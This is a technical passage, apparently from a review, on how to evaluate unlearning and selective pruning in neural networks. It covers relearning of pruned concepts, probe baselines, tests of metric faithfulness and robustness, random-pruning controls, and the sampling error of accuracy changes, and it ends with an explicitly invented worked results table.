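To track probability during unlearning, the researchers collected various answers from the original model and grouped them by likelihood. The most likely group was also the closest in meaning to the original answers. NPO and gradient ascent both raised this group's probability at first. The probability stayed high with NPO, but gradient ascent eventually damaged the model so much that the probability fell again. In one example, the model only repeated the word "always" and scored zero on all three of the paper's metrics. Such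 a score can't show whether the fact is gone, because a model in this state can't express any facts.

Probabilities also sum to 1 after pruning, but pruning doesn't directly train down a reference sentence, so the probability may move elsewhere. An evaluator can check where it went by scoring several wordings of each fact, on both the forget set and the retain set, and by reading the model's outputs.

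### Pruned concepts that came back

*Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (Lo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) was an early test of whether pruned concepts can return. The researchers finetuned three small language models to mark names in text, such as those of people and places. They ranked neurons by how distinctively each responded to place names and pruned the top half. In DistilBERT, the F1 score for all types of name fell from 0.937 to 0.034. It recovered to 0.915 after two passes of retraining on the original task and to 0.928 after eight. Earlier layers now represented place names more than they had before, and the neurons that took over had often already responded to similar concepts.

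This shows that a pruned network can regain a concept quickly, but not that the knowledge survived the pruning. The retraining data contained labelled names, so the model could have learned the task again. The first finetuning took three passes with the same settings, so recovering in two is not clearly faster than learning from scratch. DistilGPT2 also recovered after Lo and colleagues pruned the same number of neurons at random. Its F1 score fell from 0.443 to 0.219 and then rose to 0.453 after eight passes. The experiment lacked a control model that had never learned to mark names but received the same retraining.

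Yong and colleagues later made such a comparison with image classifiers. They briefly re-exposed their models to the forgotten class and counted the passes until accuracy on it reached 90%. Seven of the ten models retrained without the class reached that level, after 44 to 48 passes. All three runs with SSD took 25 to 35 passes, and two of the three runs with POUR-D, a relative of POUR-P, took 15 or 16. These models recovered the class sooner than the retrained ones, which suggests that some useful information about it had remained.

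The other results are harder to interpret. SCRUB reached the threshold after four or five passes, but its accuracy on the retained classes was then zero, so it may have labelled everything as the forgotten class. Amnesiac never reached the threshold, even though the probe could identify 75% of the forgotten images, so a model can't always easily reuse information that a probe can read.

Habbati and colleagues tested whether it matters which weights an unlearning method changes. They ran SalUn on its usual selection of weights, on a random selection of the same size, and on all weights. On CIFAR-10, a simple classifier based on average activations recovered the forgotten class equally well in all three cases, about 52 percentage points above its result for the retrained model. On CIFAR-100, all three results were close to the retrained model's, but retraining itself had done little to make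 the class harder to recover.

Their explanation is that about 92% of the training signal for forgetting on CIFAR-10 (measured by squared gradients) falls in the final layers, whichever weights the method selects. When they restricted the changes to earlier layers, the model could still forget the class in its outputs, but the class remained linearly separable in its representation. Selective pruning might behave differently because it chooses neurons by their activations and deletes them, but the result shows that selecting weights carefully doesn't guarantee that the class is removed from the representation.

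### Lost access on the retain set

A drop in retained accuracy can also come mostly from the last layer. NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent on the forget set with normal training on the retain set. In Gao and colleagues' test on CIFAR-100 with one forgotten class, it lowered retained accuracy from 74.6% to 69.9%, a loss of 4.7 points. When a new probe replaced the last layer, the loss was 2.0 points, from 74.5% to 72.6%. More than half the loss therefore occurred because the last layer was poorly matched to the activations, which still separated the classes.

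Probes need a baseline too, because they can learn to separate classes that the network never learned. For retained knowledge, the baseline should be a network that was not trained on the retained classes. Probe accuracy can be lower than output accuracy if the retained knowledge is undamaged. In the retrained CIFAR-10 model, output accuracy on the retained classes was 94.7% and probe accuracy was 90.5%, probably because the probe could output any of the ten classes and assigned some retained images to the forgotten one.

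In Kim and colleagues' ImageNet test, SCRUB and gradient ascent both lowered accuracy on the retained classes, but gradient ascent did far more damage to the model's features. The researchers labelled each Office-Home picture according to the five pictures with the most similar activations. The labels were correct for 80.3% of pictures with the original model, 74.7% after SCRUB and 29.7% after gradient ascent. SCRUB left the features largely usable, so some of its 11-point loss on the retained classes may have been lost access to knowledge the model still had. However, Office-Home doesn't test those classes directly, so the comparison can't show how much of either method's loss was recoverable.

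UNSIR is a clearer case. In Yong and colleagues' experiment, a new probe reached only 23.9% accuracy on the retained classes, below the model's own 27.6%, so replacing the last layer would not have helped. The low accuracy may come from the settings rather than the method, since Gao and colleagues' version of UNSIR kept 91.8% accuracy on the same dataset.

Conversely, accuracy can hold steady while activations change. In Yong and colleagues' test, SCRUB's retained accuracy was 98.98%, slightly above the original model's, but its CKA on retained images was 0.819, well below the range of the retrained models. Unlearning had changed how the model represented the classes it was meant to keep, without reducing its accuracy on them in this test.

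For a pruned language model, facts may be easier to test this way than image classes. A photograph of a wolf shows that it is a wolf, but a question about an invented author's birthplace doesn't contain the answer. A probe tested on authors left out of its training should therefore do little better than guessing if the model never learned their birthplaces. If it does much better on the pruned model, that model still encodes the birthplaces, even if it no longer outputs them. A user doesn't get the answer either way, but an engineer may be able to restore access to encoded facts with a little finetuning on other questions, whereas lost facts would have to be in the training data again.

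## How can the metrics be tested, and which controls does a pruning study need?

Output scores, linear probes and activation comparisons can give conflicting results for the same model. Researchers can check which methods to trust by applying them to models they trained themselves, because they know which facts each model was trained on.

### Models with and without the knowledge

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, tested 12 metrics on 60 versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They trained 30 on data that included the facts about 20 of TOFU's invented authors, and 30 on data without those facts. Some models in the first group learned the facts from paraphrased answers or from biographies. Some in the second group learned wrong answers to the same questions, or biographies of celebrities. To separate the two groups, a metric therefore has to respond to the facts and not just to the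 style of the text.

Dorna and colleagues calculated each metric's AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, and called it the metric's faithfulness. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge scores higher than a randomly chosen model without it, with ties counting as half. Suppose three models with the knowledge score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three without it score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The model with the knowledge scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

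They then looked for cases in which a metric had missed knowledge that was still there, using a pool of about 400 unlearned models. In one check, they stored a model's weights with only 4 bits. This quantisation adds no information, so a score for remaining knowledge should not rise:

quantisation robustness = min(score before / score after, 1)

The paper prints this fraction upside down, which contradicts its own explanation that a rise counts against the metric.

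The other check was relearning. They trained the unlearned model on the forget set for one pass and gave a reference model that had never seen the facts the same training. If the unlearned model's score rises faster, it probably still had some of the knowledge:

relearning robustness = min(rise in the reference / rise in the unlearned model, 1)

| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantisation | Relearning |
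|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |

Extraction strength had the best overall result. It measures how little of the correct answer an evaluator must supply for the model to complete the rest exactly.

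ROUGE misordered about one pair of models in five, presumably because models that had learned wrong answers in the right style produced text that shared most of its words with the reference. But the faithfulness values are not precise enough to rank ROUGE below answer probability. With 30 models in each group, an AUC of 0.79 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.12, even if all the models are treated as independent.

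The robustness formulas have weaknesses too. A ratio exaggerates changes in small numbers, so a probability that rises from 0.001 to 0.002 gets a score of 0.5. This may partly explain why the probability metrics did badly under quantisation. The relearning formula also penalises a metric if unlearned models start below the reference. Suppose a model that refuses to answer starts at 0.20, the reference starts at 0.40, and both reach 0.60 after relearning. The metric gets 0.5, although the unlearned model ended up no better than the reference.

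*Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (Miao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler test of accuracy. A metric should give the retrained model the best possible score for forgetting and the untouched model the worst. ROUGE-L fails this test on TOFU, where shared wording gives even the reference models a score well above 0. The paper also requires the score to stay stable when the unlearned model later learns or unlearns something unrelated.

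### Patching activations between models

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, propose a metric based on internal activations, the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS). It requires the full model, which learned the forget set, and a reference that did not. The procedure for each question is:

1. Run the full model on the question with the correct answer supplied, and record the log-probability of the tokens that carry the fact.
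2. At one layer, replace the activations that predict those tokens with the reference model's activations, and measure how far the log-probability falls. Repeat this for every layer and keep the layers where the fall is above 0.05.
3. Do the same with the unlearned model's activations.
4. For each layer, divide the fall from step 3 by the fall from step 2 and limit the result to between 0 and 1. Average the layers, weighted by the fall from step 2.

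Suppose the reference's activations cause falls of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 at three layers, and the unlearned model's activations cause falls of 0.1, 0.4 and 1.2. The ratios are 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and the weighted average is 0.71. A score of 0 means the full model can still recover the fact from the unlearned model's activations, and a score of 1 means it can recover no more of the fact from them than from the reference's activations.

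Lee and colleagues compared UDS with 19 other metrics, using 30 models with the knowledge, 30 without it and 150 unlearned models. UDS had the highest faithfulness, at 0.971, and the best overall robustness, scoring 0.968 for quantisation and 0.900 for relearning. CKA, the similarity measure from the previous section, poorly separated models with the knowledge from those without it, with a faithfulness of 0.648. It scored only 0.013 for robustness to relearning, because even brief training rearranges a model's activations.

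The same researchers designed both the winning metric and part of the test, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence. Their new robustness formulas penalise falls in a score as well as rises. With these formulas and a different set of unlearned models, ROUGE's relearning score was 0.20 instead of 0.48, and answer probability's quantisation score was 0.92 instead of 0.60. ROUGE's faithfulness score, whose formula had not changed, was 0.72. The metrics' robustness scores therefore depend heavily on the details of the test.

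### The same test for images and text

*Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 metrics on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the multimodal model from the MANU experiments. BLEU, which counts short word sequences shared by two texts, ranked first overall, and ROUGE-L ranked second. ROUGE-L's faithfulness was 0.870, higher than in either study of text-only models. The wording of the reference answers and of the models' training data probably explains part of this difference, so a faithfulness value from one benchmark may not apply to another.

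Classification and cloze accuracy, two of the four scores in the MANU experiments, had a faithfulness of only 0.604 and 0.626. Both were very stable under quantisation and relearning, but stability is of little use if a score hardly distinguishes a model that knows the facts from one that doesn't. The most faithful metric, at 0.991, was a statistical test that compares the model's answers with a reference model's using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

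### Comparing whole output distributions

TOFU's own measure of forgetting, forget quality, applies the same statistical test to the truth ratios of the unlearned model and a reference model. It depends on the wording of a few prepared answers. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which gradient ascent raised forget quality from −20.73 to −5.03, where 0 is best, but the model still repeated the original text word for word in the answers shown.

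Their alternative, FADE, uses answers that the models generate themselves. With R for the reference and U for the unlearned model,

FADE = E[ln(p_R(x) / p_U(x))] for answers x from R + E[ln(p_U(x) / p_R(x))] for answers x from U

where E is the average over sampled answers. This is the KL divergence in both directions added together. Cho and colleagues sampled 100 answers per question from each model. They also calculated FADE between references trained with different random seeds, which gives the lowest value that an unlearned model could reasonably reach.

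None of the five methods tested on Llama-3.1-8B came close to this baseline, and gradient ascent moved the model further from the reference as training continued. One question was about the profession of an invented author's father. The reference models, which had never learned the answer, gave plausible jobs such as videographer or dermatologist. After unlearning with NPO, the model assigned a probability below one in ten billion to each of the reference models' ten most likely answers and wrote mostly gibberish. FADE is large in this case, but it would also be large for a model that still gave the correct answer with high probability, so FADE alone doesn't show whether a method removed too little or destroyed too much.

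### These tests are about forgetting

All of these tests check whether a metric detects knowledge that should be gone. A metric could do this perfectly and still miss damage to everything else. UDS, for example, can't exceed 1, so it gives the same score to a model that matches the reference and to one that unlearning has ruined. Lee and colleagues advise checking utility separately.

Damaged models can score well in these tests, because a model that can hardly answer anything won't reveal forgotten facts either. In Chen and colleagues' comparison of unlearning methods, gradient ascent was the most robust to attempts at recovering the knowledge, but it reduced the model's utility score from 0.421 to 0.066. To avoid this problem, Dorna and colleagues excluded models that had lost more than 20% of their utility, but they measured this loss with TOFU's Model Utility, which they had not tested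 in the same way.

Researchers could test side-effect metrics in a similar way, by training models with and without some of the facts that count as retained and checking whether a retention score separates them. Because side effects are usually partial, the test should include small losses. Lee and colleagues did something similar for forgetting. They applied UDS to 1-billion-parameter models that had never been trained on 10%, 50% or 100% of the forget set, and got scores of 0.15, 0.50 and 1.00. A retention score that could detect the loss of 5% and 10% of the retained facts would be more trustworthy than one that only separates intact models from severely damaged ones.

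Cho and colleagues suggest that FADE could also be applied to the retain set. It would measure how far the outputs there are from the reference's, but not whether the difference is harmful.

### Random pruning as a control

Even a well-tested metric can't alone show why a pruned model got worse, because removing any 5% of a network's neurons may do some harm. To find out whether the choice of neurons mattered, a researcher has to prune a second copy of the model at random, removing the same number of neurons from each layer, and measure both models in the same way. Matching only the total is not enough, because some layers tolerate pruning better than others. If the method includes finetuning after pruning, the randomly pruned model needs the same finetuning.

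A stricter control is also useful for selective pruning. The method tends to select neurons with low activity on general text, and removing such neurons may be fairly harmless whatever they do on the forget set. The control could therefore prune random neurons with similar average activity on general text. If this does as little damage to retained skills but leaves the target skill intact, then the selected neurons' activity on the forget set explains why selective pruning damaged the target skill.

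Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, show how a random control changes the interpretation of a result. Their method finetunes a small set of components that seem to produce a model's answers about hazardous biology. To check whether unlearning had changed this mechanism, they estimated the importance of its connections before and after, and divided the total change by the original total. This ratio was 1.143 for the chosen components and 0.743 for a random set of the same size, at about the same level of forgetting. Since even the random set's 0.743 would have looked like strong evidence of a dismantled mechanism on its own, only the difference of 0.400 supports the choice of components.

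### Comparing methods at equal forgetting

An unlearning method can score well on retention even if it removes nothing. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, MANU had a utility of 0.439, slightly above the model's 0.421 before unlearning, but its forgetting score barely changed, from 0.687 to 0.684. With these settings, the high utility does not show how selective the pruning was.

The same problem arises if two methods stop at different points. In Pochinkov and Schoots' experiments, the later pruning steps were less selective than the first ones. Another method that removed more of the target could therefore look worse than their early results, even if it did less damage than theirs at every level of forgetting.

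Researchers can avoid this by measuring each method at several strengths, plotting retained performance against forgetting, and comparing side effects at the same level of forgetting. Suppose method A loses 3 points on retained questions when the forget-set score has fallen by 40 points, and 9 points when it has fallen by 60. Method B loses 5 points when the forget-set score has fallen by 50. A straight line between A's two results gives a loss of 6 points at 50, so B has slightly smaller side effects at that level.

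### Reference models

One retrained reference model is often too few, because models that differ only in their random seed give different answers. With three or more references, a researcher can check whether the pruned model lies outside their normal range, as Cho and colleagues did with FADE.

Miao and colleagues object that anyone who has a retrained model can use it and doesn't need unlearning. That is a good reason not to require a retrained model for every deletion request, but a study can still train references on a small scale to test whether a method works. When there is no reference, Miao and colleagues suggest starting from the public model that the developer finetuned. It never saw the private facts, but it also lacks the influence of the retained finetuning data. They estimate that influence with validation questions on which neither model was trained, and correct for it. This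 works only for knowledge that entered the model during finetuning.

### Separate data and several seeds

A pruning study needs separate examples for ranking the neurons, deciding when to stop, and measuring the result. If a study uses the same retained texts to rank the neurons and test the model, the side effects on other texts may be larger than those it measures, because the method has spared the neurons that the tested texts need. For TOFU, the researcher should keep all 20 questions about an author in the same part of the data, because they share facts.

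Choosing the best of many settings on the test data also inflates the result. Suppose 20 settings all have a true accuracy of 90%, and each measured accuracy has a standard error of 1.7 points. If the errors are independent, the best setting will score about 93% on average. Errors on the same questions are correlated, so the inflation is smaller, but it still favours methods with more settings to try. Chen and colleagues evaluated all methods with the same protocol, but they chose each method's best version on the same data they used for the reported results.

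Repeating an experiment with several seeds shows whether the result depends on chance. In random pruning, the seed determines which neurons are removed. In selective pruning, the ranking of neurons depends on which texts the researcher samples, so each run should use a new sample. If the study includes finetuning, the order of the training examples should also vary. A report of five runs should include the spread and the worst run, since an average could hide a run in which pruning removed a critical neuron.

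### How large is the sampling error?

More seeds don't make up for a small test set. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

For 300 questions and an accuracy of 90%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300) = 0.034, or ±3.4 points. The formula is valid only if the answers are independent. If the questions cover 15 authors, with 20 questions each, and answers about the same author have a correlation of 0.1, the margin grows to about ±5.8 points.

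Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 87% after pruning. If the two models had answered different sets of 300 questions, the margin of error of the difference would be ±5.1 points, and the fall could easily be chance. But a pruning study can give both models the same questions. Most answers are then right both times or wrong both times, and these say nothing about the direction of the change. Only the flips matter. If b answers go from correct to wrong and c from wrong to correct, the margin of error of the change in accuracy is

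1.96 × √( b + c − (b − c)² / n ) / n

With 12 losses and 3 gains, the change is −3 points with a margin of ±2.5, so the loss is probably real. McNemar's test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, if losses and gains were equally likely. For 12 against 3, that probability is 3.5%.

The advantage shrinks as the number of flips grows. With 25 losses and 16 gains, accuracy also falls by 3 points, but the margin is ±4.2 points. The flips are real in both cases, at least with deterministic decoding. The margin reflects uncertainty about whether the model would also do worse on other questions of the same kind.

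These formulas also help choose the size of a test set. If about 5% of answers flip, a paired comparison needs about 1,900 questions to measure the change in accuracy to within one point. With separate question sets and accuracy near 90%, each model would need about 6,900.

### An invented results table

Suppose an engineer prunes a language model to make it forget 20 invented authors. The engineer tests each group of facts with 300 independent four-option questions. The engineer also asks the same questions without the options, and a judge model marks the written answers. As a control, the engineer prunes the same number of neurons per layer at random and averages the results over five draws.

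| Pruning and test set | Mean margin | Correct to wrong / wrong to correct | Accuracy | Chance-corrected retention | Written answers judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, authors to forget | 4.0 → 0.2 | 165 / 6 | 90% → 37% | 0.18 | 88% → 4% |
| Targeted, other invented authors | 4.1 → 2.9 | 30 / 9 | 90% → 83% | 0.89 | 88% → 70% |
| Targeted, real authors | 3.0 → 2.1 | 14 / 13 | 75% → 74.7% | 0.99 | 61% → 55% |
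| Targeted, world facts | 5.0 → 5.6 | 6 / 6 | 85% → 85% | 1.00 | 80% → 74% |
| Random, authors to forget | 4.0 → 3.8 | 9 / 6 | 90% → 89% | 0.98 | 88% → 82% |
| Random, other invented authors | 4.1 → 3.9 | 10 / 7 | 90% → 89% | 0.98 | 88% → 82% |
| Random, world facts | 5.0 → 4.9 | 8 / 5 | 85% → 84% | 0.98 | 80% → 74% |

After targeted pruning, the model almost never writes the right answer to questions about the authors it was meant to forget, but it still picks that answer from the list 37% of the time. The margin of error is ±5.5 points, so this is clearly above the 25% expected from guessing. The model may have some remaining knowledge, or it may be ruling out implausible options. A reference model not trained on these authors would help distinguish the two explanations, since it could rule out the same options.

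For the other invented authors, accuracy fell by 7 points, with a paired margin of ±4.0, so the loss is probably real. Random pruning lowered it by only 1 point. The score for written answers fell by 18 points, compared with 6 for random pruning, so about 12 points come from the choice of neurons. The model can apparently still recognise some answers that it no longer writes. The engineer should read a sample of the failures to see whether they are wrong facts, refusals or garbled text.

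On the Real Authors set, accuracy hardly changed, but 27 answers flipped and the mean margin fell by almost a third. The paired margin of error is ±3.4 points, so the test can't rule out a loss of 3 points on similar questions. With the smaller margins, another round of pruning might flip many more answers. This set has no random control, so the engineer can't tell how much of the change is due to the choice of neurons.

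On world facts, the mean margin rose but accuracy stayed the same. The logits may just have spread further apart, so the rise is not evidence of improvement. Scores for the written answers fell by 6 points, even though the retention score of 1.00 suggests no damage. They fell by the same amount after random pruning, so the likely cause is the number of neurons removed. Pruning fewer neurons might help more than ranking them better.

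After random pruning, the model still writes 82% of the answers it was supposed to forget. The engineer can conclude that the choice of neurons mattered for forgetting, but not that this method is better than other ways of unlearning. To test that, the engineer would need to apply another unlearning method, stop when the model also writes only 4% of the answers about the 20 authors, and compare the results.
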